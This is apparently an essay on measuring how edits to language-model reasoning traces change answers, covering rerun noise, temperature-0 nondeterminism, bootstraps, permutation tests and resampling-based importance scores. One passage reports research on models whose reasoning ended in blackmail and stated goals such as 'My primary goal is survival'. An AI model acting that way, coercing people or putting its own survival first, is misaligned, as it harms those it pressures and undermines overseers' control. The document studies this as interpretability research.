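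Many experiments start from traces that reached the correct answer, since an edit can't break an answer that is already wrong. This selection makes accuracy appear to fall on a rerun even without an edit. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 problems and solves each of the other 50 in 60 per cent of runs. In one run it gets about 80 right. If the researcher reruns only those 80, with no edit, the model again solves the 50 easy ones but only about 18 of the 30 harder ones, so accuracy appears to fall from 100 to 85 per cent.

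The opposite happens with the 20 wrong traces. A rerun with no edit gets 12 of them right, which looks like a repair rate of 60 per cent. To test whether a check corrects errors, a researcher might collect wrong traces, insert "Let me check this" at an early point and let the model continue. Much of the apparent repair could come from the new attempt rather than from the inserted sentence.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* rates a step as important if corrupting it repeatedly makes an originally successful trace fail. On the harder problems in the example, 40 per cent of unedited reruns would fail too, so only failures above that rate are evidence about the step. Selecting successful traces does not bias the comparison if the researcher uses one run to choose them and then draws fresh rollouts for both conditions. If accuracy is 85 per cent in the fresh unedited rollouts and 80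 per cent in the edited ones, the edit lowered accuracy by 5 points, not the 20 points found by comparing the edited rollouts with the original traces, which all succeeded.

### Two hundred problems, with and without an edit

Suppose a researcher draws three rollouts from the same prefix for each of 200 problems: an original, a second unedited one and an edited one. The second unedited answer differs from the original on 20 problems, and the edited answer differs from the original on 36. The flip rates are 10 and 18 per cent, a difference of 8 percentage points.

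If the two counts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.18 × 0.82/200), or about 3.4 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 15 points. The edit probably has some effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

The counts aren't independent, because they come from the same problems and use the same original run. In a *paired* analysis, the researcher notes which problems flipped under which condition. A problem that flipped in both, or in neither, contributes nothing to the difference. Let b be the number that flipped only with the edit, c the number that flipped only without it, and n the number of problems. The difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. The same totals of 20 and 36 can give quite different precision:

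| Flipped in both | Only with the edit | Only without it | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 3.4 points | 1.3 to 14.7 |
| 12 | 24 | 8 | 2.8 points | 2.6 to 13.4 |
| 20 | 16 | 0 | 1.9 points | 4.2 to 11.8 |

The first row is roughly what we would expect if flips were independent. The second is more realistic because flips tend to fall on the same contested problems. If the 20 unedited flips come from 48 problems whose answers split 70/30, two further unedited runs would both differ from the original on about 10 of the 48.

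*Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) found this concentration in agents that carry out tasks on websites and can read a page in more than one way. On tasks that the agents could solve in several of these ways, 48 to 52 per cent of outcomes changed between runs, compared with 2.9 per cent on the other tasks.

Pairing doesn't help much when the effect is small. In the earlier deletion example, removing a useful check changed about 3 answers in 100, which would lower accuracy from, say, 90 to 87 per cent. A researcher would need about 1,800 problems to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall at the 5 per cent significance level, assuming one rollout per condition and no gain from pairing. An experiment on 200 problems could therefore find "no significant effect" of deleting checks even if the checks work.

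### Temperature zero does not remove the problem

As Shah noted, output can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large Qwen3 model. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

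The post explains how rounding leads to this. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, so the order of additions affects the result. That order depends on how many requests the server processes together (the *batch size*), which varies with how busy the server is. Users can't see or control the batch size. Many people assume instead that the order varies because thousands of graphics-processor cores finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because the same multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time.

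Thinking Machines Lab replaced the routines involved with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the modified server took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another program for running models. Researchers can use such a mode with open-weight models, but usually not through a company's interface.

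Different texts often lead to the same answer, so answers change less than the texts do. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a four-billion-parameter model at temperature 0 on 3,380 mathematics, multiple-choice and coding questions. Rane repeated the run, sometimes only restarting the software and sometimes sending the same questions in a different order.

| What changed between two runs | After a restart | After reordering the questions |
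|---|---|---|
| Any part of the text | 24.56% | 29.00% |
| The extracted answer | 3.01% | 3.57% |
| Whether the answer was right | 1.38% | 1.72% |

Long solutions varied most. On a set of harder mathematics problems, where the model could write up to 4,096 tokens, changes in server settings that should have had no effect switched 4.5 to 6.5 per cent of answers between right and wrong. On one simpler word problem, the model answered 26 in three ordinary runs. In a run with *prefix caching*, which stores the processed beginning of a prompt for reuse, its solution matched the earlier text for almost half its length, then had one extra word and ended with the answer 13.

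Editing experiments often reuse a prefix this way, and researchers may run all the unedited traces on one day and the edited ones on another. Rane found that prefix caching changed no more answers than reordering did, so the extra noise from caching is probably small. Mixing edited and unedited requests in random order would keep differences in caching or timing from correlating with the edit.

Temperature 0 also isn't always available. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that some reasoning models don't accept it when reasoning is switched on.

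### One greedy path hides the distribution

Even when output is perfectly repeatable, a single run at temperature 0 does not show how likely the other paths were. An edit that lowers the most likely token's probability from 95 to 55 per cent does not change which token is chosen, but one that lowers it from 51 to 49 per cent can change the answer, for example when two options in a multiple-choice question are nearly tied.

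The greedy path does not always lead to the most common answer either. Suppose the model starts its next line with "Let" 40 per cent of the time, and those rollouts always end in 408. It starts with "We" or "So" 30 per cent of the time each, and those rollouts always end in 399. At temperature 0 the model starts with "Let" and answers 408, although 60 per cent of its sampled rollouts end in 399.

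*Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) deliberately uses a single greedy trace per problem. The method finds points where the model was uncertain about the next token, blocks the model's access to earlier chunks of text at those points, and measures how its token probabilities shift. The rest of the trace is unchanged, so the comparison has no sampling noise. But a sampled run could easily have gone another way at those points, and the method doesn't follow those other paths. Its scores therefore describe what influenced one trace. Chang leaves a direct comparison with resampling to future work.

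### Measured base rates

Few experiments that edit traces report how often answers change without an edit. Studies that change a system's inputs or settings give some idea of the range, though they don't edit traces and usually rerun the model from the question.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured how often models change their answer when the options of a multiple-choice question are reordered. For comparison, they also asked three closed models the same questions twice with the options in the same order, each time requiring a one-letter reply. Repeating the question changed 1.7, 6.2 and 16.8 per cent of answers. Reordering the options changed 1.6, 6.7 and 21.0 per cent, so for two of the three models, reordering changed about as many answers as repeating the question. Across four orderings, the third model changed its answer at least once on 34.2 per cent of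 questions. Without the repeats, that figure could be mistaken for the effect of order alone.

Ning expanded the collection of documents from which a system retrieved evidence. The system answered 400 questions twice with each collection, and Ning used a model to judge whether the answers differed in meaning. Between the small collection and the large one, 21.1 per cent of answers differed. However, 10.9 per cent differed between two runs on the same collection, so about half of the apparent effect was noise. When any difference in wording counted, the figures were 81.2 and 74.8 per cent. The criterion for counting two answers as the same can therefore change a study's base rate about sevenfold.

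| Setting | What counts as a change | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| One small model at temperature 0 (Rane) | Right to wrong or the reverse | 1.4–1.7% |
| Three closed models, one-letter replies (Ok and colleagues) | A different option | 1.7–16.8% |
| Retrieved documents, short free answers (Ning) | A different meaning | 10.9% |
| Web agents at temperature 0 (*Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*) | A different task outcome | 12.1–14.3% |

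The high rate for the web agents partly reflects changes in the websites between runs, which is one reason replaying an agent's run needs its own methods. These rates would not transfer to an editing experiment with another model, task or prefix, but they show that a flip rate of 10 per cent after an edit may be pure noise in one setting and well above the noise in another.

A base rate measured from two runs is only an estimate. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared 14 models and found that 221 of 4,116 graded results, or 5.37 per cent, changed between two runs. The paper treated a lead of 5.78 per cent as real because it exceeded that rate, but reported that a slightly higher estimate would have reversed this conclusion. Even if all 4,116 results were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the rate would be about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent, which includes 5.78.

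Rane ran into the same difficulty. Across three restarts of an identical setup, each pair of runs differed on between 25 and 62 questions. When the pair with the fewest differences set the base rate, Rane's automatic test rejected the remaining restart, even though its setup was the same. Rane recommends at least three repeat runs, including some with the questions in a different order.

### Repeated rollouts and intervals

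Drawing several rollouts per problem in each condition gives a better estimate of p(a) and q(a), but rollouts from the same problem aren't independent evidence about the edit's general effect. A hundred rollouts from one problem give a precise estimate of the edit's effect on that problem only.

Suppose a researcher can afford 2,000 rollouts per condition. Every problem splits about 70/30, and the true effect of the edit varies between problems with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average effect is then:

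| Problems | Rollouts per problem and condition | If all rollouts counted as independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 100 | 1.4 points | 2.7 points |

The design with 200 problems loses almost no precision and gives a base rate for every problem. The design with 20 problems makes sense when the researcher cares about particular steps in particular traces, but a calculation that ignores the grouping would understate its standard error by about half.

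This mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as showing that the correct standard error is in some cases more than three times the usual one.

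The usual remedy is a *cluster bootstrap*. The researcher draws problems at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeping all the edited and unedited rollouts for each drawn problem. The researcher then computes the difference between conditions on this new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Ning used 50,000 repetitions and Rane 2,000. All edits to the same problem belong to one cluster, even if they are to different steps or different traces. The 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues analysed came from ten problems, so a bootstrap on them would have ten clusters, and intervals based on so few clusters tend to be too narrow.

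### Permutation tests and many steps

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Suppose that 9 of 10 unedited rollouts end in 399, and 5 of 10 edited ones do. If the edit had no effect, the labels "edited" and "unedited" would be arbitrary, so the researcher pools the 20 answers and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten. The group labelled "unedited" gets at least nine of the fourteen 399s in about 7 per cent of splits. With ten rollouts on each side, a fall from 90 to 50 per cent is therefore not significant at the 5 per cent level, even in a one-sided test.

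Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, extended this to whole sets of cases. They edited medical descriptions, for instance by swapping the patient's gender, and asked two Llama models three yes-or-no questions about treatment. (These were also edits to the input rather than to a trace.) They drew ten answers from the original and ten from the edited description, shuffled the labels separately within each case, and recomputed the average difference 10,000 times. The p-value is:

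p = (1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Answers changed by more than repeated sampling would explain in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 the change no longer stood out when compared with the effect of a paraphrase. Cases in which all 20 answers agree contribute nothing to the test, so only 7 to 80 of the 100 cases were informative, depending on the combination. On one question, the two models' answers shifted by almost the same amount after the gender swap, but the shift was significant only for the larger model because its answers varied less between repeats. A significant result for one model and a null result for another may therefore reflect how much each model's answers vary without an edit rather than the strength of the edit.

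Testing every sentence of a trace creates many chances for a false positive. In a trace of 144 sentences, the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' study, a 5 per cent threshold would flag about seven even if none had any effect. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00035 here. The smallest p-value a permutation test can produce is 1/(1 + number of shuffles), so no sentence could pass with 1,000 shuffles, and about 2,900 are needed.

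Picking the most influential step also exaggerates its influence. With 100 rollouts on each side and a 70/30 split, the measured effect of a step with no real effect varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The largest of 144 such effects would average about 17 points if the estimates were independent. Researchers can avoid this by choosing steps with half of the rollouts and measuring them with the other half, or by deciding beforehand to test only the verification steps.

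### KL divergence from few rollouts

Another problem with Kullback–Leibler divergence is that it can't be negative, so chance differences between two sets of rollouts push the average estimate above zero even when the edit does nothing. *Two-dimensional Parallel Tempering for Constrained Optimization* (2025), a paper on an unrelated sampling method, derives the standard approximation. For t draws from a known distribution over k possible answers, the average divergence between the sample and the distribution is about (k − 1)/(2t). An editing experiment compares two samples, which doubles the figure to (k − 1)/t when each has t rollouts.

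With two possible answers and 100 rollouts per side, the bias is 0.01, which is small compared with the divergence of 0.31 in the earlier example. With five answers and ten rollouts, the formula gives 0.4, more than the effect in that example. The approximation is crude for samples that small, but it shows the scale. Adding more problems doesn't reduce the bias, because each estimate is too high on average.

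The bias also depends on where in the trace the step is. Early in the trace, the model may still reach 11 different answers, but by the time it checks its result, it may reach only two. With 100 rollouts per side, an early step with no effect would score about 0.10 and a late check with no effect about 0.01. Ranking steps by raw divergence could therefore favour planning over checking even if neither had any effect. To correct for this, the researcher can compute the divergence between two equally large batches of unedited rollouts from the same prefix and subtract it from the raw score. Shuffling the labels, as in the permutation test, also corrects for the bias.

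If an answer appears before the edit but never after it, the estimated divergence is infinite. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small number to every answer's count, but with few rollouts the size of that number affects the score. The permutation test by Yang and colleagues uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two.

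### Net and gross flips

Accuracy can stay almost constant while many answers change. One of Rane's server settings, which stored some intermediate results at lower precision, turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong compared with one reference run. The net change was 2 answers in 3,380, but the gross change was 124. In Ning's study, 46 of 800 comparisons went from matching the reference answer to not matching it and 34 went the other way, a net loss of 1.5 points and a gross change of 10 per cent. In another 155 comparisons, one non-matching answer replaced another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

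Net change shows whether verification steps improve accuracy, while gross change shows whether answers depend on them. If the checks fix five errors and introduce five, deleting them would not change accuracy, even though they affect ten answers. However, gross change includes the base flip rate, and Ning's transition counts have not been corrected for it. If traces were not selected for being correct, the base flip rate does not inflate net change, because unedited reruns gain and lose correct answers equally often on average.

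A study that deletes checks should therefore count the answers that changed from right to wrong, from wrong to right and from one wrong answer to another, and report the same three counts between two sets of unedited rollouts. If deletion turns 12 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, while an unedited rerun turns 4 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, then deletion produces 8 more changes from right to wrong than the rerun and no more from wrong to right. We would expect this difference if the checks repair errors and rarely raise false alarms.

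## What does resampling from a step measure, and what does it miss?

Repeated rollouts help separate an edit's effect from chance, and they can also replace the edit. Instead of deleting or rewriting a check, the researcher goes back to the point just before it and lets the model write something else. The model then writes the whole trace itself and finishes its reasoning before it answers. But the result depends on what the model writes in place of the check and on which of those alternatives the researcher counts.

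### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues score each sentence of a trace in four steps:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Cut the trace just before the sentence, and let the model finish it 100 times, which puts a new sentence in that place.
3. Discard the rollouts from step 2 whose new sentence means nearly the same as the original.
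4. Compare the answers in the remaining rollouts with the answers from step 1.

They call the result *counterfactual importance*:

importance of Sᵢ = KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

- Sᵢ is the sentence under test, the i-th in the original trace.
- Tᵢ is the sentence the model writes in its place.
- A is the final answer of a rollout that keeps Sᵢ, and A′ is the final answer of a rollout that has Tᵢ instead.
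- p is the share of rollouts that give each possible answer.
- Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The test is whether the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, is below 0.8.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier example, with the regenerated answers as P and the answers with the sentence kept as Q.

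Suppose a small model has written 17 × 24 = 418 and 418 − 9 = 409 by itself, and its next sentence is "Let me redo the multiplication". With that sentence kept, 90 of 100 rollouts end in 399 and the rest in 409. When the model regenerates the sentence, the rollouts divide like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the model does instead | Rollouts | Ending in 399 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the same check in similar words | 70 | 63 |
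| Writes something else, but checks later | 20 | 18 |
| Never checks | 10 | 1 |

Without step 3, the comparison is between 82 and 90 per cent, and the divergence is only 0.03. Most of the regenerated rollouts contain the same check, so they end the same way. Discarding those 70 leaves 19 correct answers in 30, or 63 per cent, and the score rises to 0.25. (An appendix to the paper suggests that the unfiltered score may overestimate sentences that the model keeps rewriting in similar form. The arithmetic here points the other way, because similar replacements dilute the difference.)

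*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) instead measures a step's *advantage*, which is how far the step moves the expected outcome from its baseline. In the example, the check moves accuracy from 82 to 90 per cent, an advantage of 8 points. Unlike the divergence, the advantage has a sign, so it distinguishes a repair from a new error. But its average over everything the model might write at that point is always zero, so a check that the model starts in every rollout has no advantage, even if it repairs most errors. In a related case from the paper, a strong model evaluating a Boolean expression gets the right answer whichever step it resamples from.

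### What the scores show for checks

Bogdan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, ten times on each of 1,000 problems to choose ten test problems. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each of the ten. Planning and uncertainty steps scored higher than calculations and recalled facts, and a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same problems.

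The appendix covers the rarer types. Self-checking sentences tend to come in the second half of a trace and have lower scores, and statements of the final answer have the lowest. The labels make it hard to tell whether the low self-checking scores mean that checks matter little. In one published trace, "Let me go through each step again" is labeled as self-checking, while "let me check the hundreds place for 4's again" is labeled as an expression of uncertainty, though both announce a check. Some checks are therefore counted under the high-scoring "uncertainty" type, and the self-checking type includes sentences that only report a check's result, such as "Correct".

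Self-checking sentences are also rare. Going by the published frequencies, they make up at most about 7 per cent of sentences, and the traces cover only ten problems.

The trace with the hundreds place also shows that an influential check need not be a useful one. The model had to count how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counted 48 fours in the units place, where there are 49, and reached 89 instead of 90. Its late recheck went to the hundreds place, where its count was already right. For this trace Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect of one sentence on another, which is the difference in how often a sentence similar to the later one appears with and without the earlier one. The recheck raised the chance of the final-answer sentence by 41 percentage points. It seems to have settled the model on a wrong answer. (The similarity test might also accept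 a final-answer sentence with a different number in it, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

A check's resampling score also depends on how the check is divided into sentences. In the trace about the binary digits of 66666, the model decides in sentence 12 to recheck its first answer of 20, and in sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal. Expected accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and jumps at sentence 13. In a post about the study, Bogdan and Macar report that other sentences at that position usually led to wrong answers. Resampling therefore attributes the gain to the change of method and none of it to the decision to recheck. Yet when the researchers blocked attention to sentence 12, the sentences where the model notices and explains the discrepancy were among the most affected. To measure what a check contributes, a researcher should treat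 the whole passage as one step.

### When a deleted check comes back

In 20 of the rollouts in the table above, the model replaces the check with something else but then runs the check a few lines later. Counterfactual importance treats these as rollouts without the check, so it underestimates the check's effect. This is especially likely with reasoning models, because they often go back over their work.

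Macar and colleagues measure how persistently an idea returns, which they call its *resilience*. They regenerate the trace from the tested sentence and find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they add one to the resilience count and regenerate again from the new sentence. They stop when the idea no longer appears or the count reaches a maximum.

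Their second score, *counterfactual++ importance*, uses only rollouts from which the idea has disappeared completely:

importance++ of Sᵢ = KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Here Tⱼ is any sentence from the regenerated one onwards. In the example, only the ten rollouts that never check remain, and one of them ends in 399. The score is 1.76, compared with 0.25 for the simpler measure and 0.03 with no filter.

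Macar and colleagues applied both scores to four models in the blackmail scenario, with 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail and 100 rollouts per sentence. The simpler score was about equally high for every type of sentence, so it didn't show which ones drove the decision. With counterfactual++ importance, sentences that formulate a plan stood out. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. They were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four attempts. The researchers conclude that these statements are probably rationalisations, although they don't regard the result as definitive.

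The experiment included no checks among its sentence types, so it shows what the stricter score can reveal but not how much verification matters. Resilience is also hard to interpret for checks, because a check that keeps returning might be a response to something doubtful in the trace or a verbal habit.

### Which rollouts survive the filter

The counterfactual++ importance formula selects rollouts by what happens later in them, which can distort the comparison. A model probably checks more often when something has gone wrong, so the rollouts that never return to the check may be the easy ones.

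Discarding rollouts in which the model checks again can make a useful check look harmful. Suppose a researcher removes a check from the trace for a longer problem and draws 100 rollouts. In 60 of them the calculation goes smoothly and the model never checks, and 57 end correctly. In the other 40 a number looks odd and the model checks it, and 28 end correctly. With the original check kept, 85 of 100 are correct. If the researcher discards the 40 rollouts with a new check, accuracy without the check is 57 in 60, or 95 per cent, so the check appears to lower accuracy. But suppose only 16 of those 40 would have ended correctly if the model had been unable to check. Accuracy without any checking would then be 73 per cent, so checking raises accuracy by 12 percentage points.

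The resilience procedure reduces this problem. It keeps the 40 difficult rollouts and has the model write something else at the point where the check reappeared. Since Macar and colleagues identify their rollouts through this procedure, their results are probably less biased than the formula alone suggests. Some selection remains, because the procedure drops rollouts that still contain the idea after the maximum number of resamples. In a study of checks, these would be the rollouts where the model was most inclined to check.

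The surviving rollouts can also be very unusual as a whole. If a model has three natural opportunities to check and takes each of them 90 per cent of the time, only one rollout in 1,000 contains no check. The model would almost never produce that complete trace, even though each sentence in it is on-policy. A sample of 100 rollouts may leave none to compare. Bogdan and colleagues warn that even their simpler score becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts pass the filter. Estimates of the divergence are also biased upwards in small samples.

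A researcher should report the number of rollouts and their accuracy at each stage of filtering: all regenerated rollouts, those that replace the check, and those that never return to it. If accuracy rises as the filter gets stricter, the filter is probably selecting easy rollouts.

### Deciding when two sentences are the same

The threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity between original and regenerated sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' data, so about half of all replacements count as different by construction. Half would still have counted as different if the model's alternatives had been much closer to the original sentences. Macar and colleagues also use the median, but with another embedding model and other traces, so "different" may not mean the same thing in the two studies.

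Embeddings are particularly poorly suited to comparing checks. "408 − 9 = 399" and "418 − 9 = 409" have nearly the same form, and so do "The check agrees" and "The check doesn't agree". An embedding model may well rate both pairs as similar, and the filter would then discard replacements in which the check had a different result, although these are the most informative. The filter could also make the opposite error and keep "Running the numbers once more" as a replacement for "Let me double-check" because their similarity falls below the threshold, even though both start the same check.

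Context helps to identify what a sentence does. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, small classifiers predicted from a model's activations whether a step was important. Their accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 per cent when the model processed the step without the preceding text. To identify checks, it would be better for a person or a language model to read each regenerated passage in context and decide whether it tests the earlier result. The researcher should also repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser criterion, since a finding that depends on the exact threshold is weak.

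### Checks after the answer has settled

When nearly all rollouts give the same correct answer, resampling can't distinguish a working check from one that does nothing. If 98 per cent are correct before the check, a perfect check can add only 2 percentage points, which is about the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two batches of 100 rollouts.

Published studies often exclude such checks beforehand, as Bogdan and colleagues do with their cut-off at 98 per cent agreement. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* keeps only the shortest opening of each trace from which the model can give the right answer, partly to remove verification, which the paper calls trivially removable. That opening contained between 34 and 64 per cent of the steps on average, depending on the model and the set of problems. The paper's finding that most steps are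 unimportant therefore applies to the steps before much of the checking.

Excluding traces that settle on the right answer makes sense, because the checks have no error to catch and a score of zero is no evidence about whether they work. But the exclusion loses information when a trace settles on a wrong answer. If 98 per cent of rollouts end in the wrong answer 409, any later check has an error to catch and almost never leads to a correction, so a score of zero is evidence that the checks don't work. Researchers should report the two groups separately.

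### Steps that hide one another

A step can also score zero because another step does the same job. Suppose the trace with 418 contains two checks, either of which would expose the error. Removing either check alone leaves accuracy at 90 per cent, so each scores zero, but removing both lowers accuracy by 80 points, to 10 per cent.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* attributes its negative results to this redundancy. The researchers changed one step at a time and left the rest of the trace in place. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with an average from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model could still give the right answer. The researchers forced the answers, so a step could also look unimportant because later lines already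 contained its result.

The researchers also removed steps cumulatively, deleting one after another for as long as the model still answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time and the remaining text stayed reasonably probable. Across five models and two sets of mathematics problems, an average of 18 to 31 per cent of the steps remained. So although hardly any single step seemed to matter, the models still needed some of them.

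The procedure still can't identify which of two duplicate steps is important. If it tries to delete the first check before the second, it labels the first removable and the second essential. Reversing the order swaps the labels. A researcher can therefore test the checks in a trace as a group as well as individually. Alternatively, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits a model of how the parts of a trace depend on each other, and this model can use data from removing several parts at once.

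*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* offers weaker evidence of redundancy, based on ten questions. When it pruned traces using its corruption scores, the average score of the retained steps rose from 0.41 to 0.88. The paper interprets this as a sign that many steps were redundant, but removing low-scoring steps raises the average even if no individual step's score changes. Higher scores for individual steps after their duplicates were removed would be clearer evidence of redundancy.

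### What it costs

By the earlier estimate, generating 100 free rollouts from every sentence of an average 144-sentence trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study takes about 30 million tokens, so all 20 traces would take about 600 million. These rollouts are enough to score every sentence, because the rollouts that start after one sentence also serve as the regenerated rollouts for the next. Counterfactual++ importance takes more tokens, because it requires another regeneration each time an idea returns. Most researchers don't have the compute to test all pairs of sentences for redundancy. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, and generating 100 rollouts from the earlier sentence of each pair would take nearly 3 billion tokens.

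Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the computation it requires, and they consider the method better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. In a study of how a model judges job applicants, they reduced the computation by drawing only one rollout from each sentence, with 500 traces for each version of a résumé. They then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters and averaged the effect within each cluster.

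The same design would suit verification steps, because researchers usually want to know whether checks work in general rather than whether one particular check did. If a check comes three-quarters of the way through a trace of average length, about 1,050 tokens remain, so drawing 100 rollouts before the check and 100 after it takes 210,000 tokens. With the tokens needed for ten such checks, a researcher could instead draw one rollout before and one after each of 1,000 checks. This would estimate the average effect far more precisely, but the researcher couldn't tell which of the 1,000 checks corrected anything.

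## Which comparison edits show that checking itself mattered?

In the example with 200 problems, editing the checks flipped 36 answers, and rerunning the problems without edits flipped 20, which is the base flip rate. If the difference is real, the edit changed some answers, but possibly for reasons unrelated to checking. Editing a check also alters some amount of text at a particular place in the trace, may leave an awkward join, and may change a number the answer depends on. Each of these could change answers even in a trace that contains no check.

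A *matched edit* separates these effects from the effect of checking. It is a comparison edit that matches the tested one in length, position, kind and strength but is applied to text that does no checking. If edits to checks flip more answers than matched edits do, the features they share can't explain the difference.

Comparing an edit with a closely matched control can remove most of its apparent effect. In one test in *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026), researchers corrupted the opening of 540 documents and appended instructions for repairing it. They then measured the model's average surprisal over the next 128 tokens of the original document. The correct repair lowered surprisal by 0.0212 per token compared with an empty set of instructions, but by only 0.0064 compared with instructions of the same type and size that left the opening wrong. The matched control therefore removed about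 70 per cent of the apparent effect.

### What to match

The position of an edit can matter whatever the edit says. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked models to choose between candidates described in short profiles and to name a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi inserted a sentence stating that fact and asked again. For comparison, Rastogi put an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same profile, and also tried both sentences in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. (These are edits to the prompt, so they say more about designing controls than about traces.)

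Asking again with no edit never changed the choice in 1,264 cases, so a comparison with unedited reruns alone would have attributed every changed choice to the missing fact. But the irrelevant sentence also changed some choices. In the version with six candidates, it did so more often in the profile the model had criticised than in the other one. The evidence that the fact itself mattered was mixed. In one set of runs, about 3.6 choices changed only with the relevant sentence for each one that changed only with the irrelevant sentence. In two other sets, the same comparison was not significant.

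The comparison line should therefore be close to the check, preferably in the same trace. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) paired deletions of steps that an argument needed with deletions of steps it didn't need. Zheng matched the pairs on difficulty, position and the length of the deleted step, but they usually came from different questions, and Zheng warns that matching can't remove every difference in meaning or difficulty. Comparing lines within one trace avoids much of that problem. The lines nearest to a check are often part of it, like "The check agrees", so the researcher first has to mark where the check begins and ends.

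The comparison line also has to be one the argument doesn't need. Suppose a researcher deletes a check from one copy of a trace and a line restating the question from another. If the answer changes more often without the check, that is evidence that checking mattered. If the researcher deletes a multiplication from the second copy instead, the experiment compares checks with calculations, and the check might still matter even if deleting it changes fewer answers.

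The control should use the same kind of edit as the test, so a deleted check should be compared with another deletion, and a corrupted number with another corrupted number. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* found that models tolerate shuffled lines almost completely but need the words intact, so a control that only shuffles lines would make nearly any corruption look important. The deletion procedure in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) includes small changes to the neighbouring transitions to keep the text fluent. A researcher who makes such changes around a deleted check should also make them around the matched deletion.

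Lines also differ in how much editing them disturbs the model. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, the researchers changed single steps in four ways, including deletion. When one kind of change to a step had a large effect on the activations of later steps, the other kinds did too. A single comparison line could be unusually sensitive or insensitive to edits, so it's safer to edit several per trace, one at a time, and average the results.

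Fluency is harder to match. *C2-Faith* (2026) uses errors written by a language model because, unlike random changes, they keep the original's mathematical style. If one edit reads naturally and the other doesn't, the model may be reacting to the difference in style. The researcher can compare the surprisal of the two edited passages under the tested model and drop pairs whose values differ widely. Rastogi applied a similar filter afterwards, keeping the third of cases in which the two inserted sentences were closest in fluency. The evidence for a main effect of the relevant sentence weakened to p = 0.099, though using a third of the data would weaken most results.

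The two edited passages should either both state the final answer or both omit it. Otherwise the model may copy a number that appears in only one condition. Rastogi rejected any inserted sentence that contained another candidate's full name. The equivalent in the pencil trace would be to reject any edited line that contains 399 or gives a different total.

A statistical adjustment can help a little when edits were made without matching. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares how much models rely on their reasoning in different languages. Some Swahili and Bengali edits rewrote or truncated the whole trace instead of altering it slightly, which could have inflated the scores. To adjust for this, the paper groups the edits into tenths by similarity to the original and subtracts each group's average score. Such an adjustment accounts only for measured features.

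### Random words and random deletions

Random words can mislead as a control for a corrupted check because they disturb a model in their own right, as Cetoli's substituted nouns did, even though they are easy to use and take no judgement. If random words flip 60 answers and a carefully corrupted check flips 36, the check seems not to matter, but the control was simply a much harsher edit.

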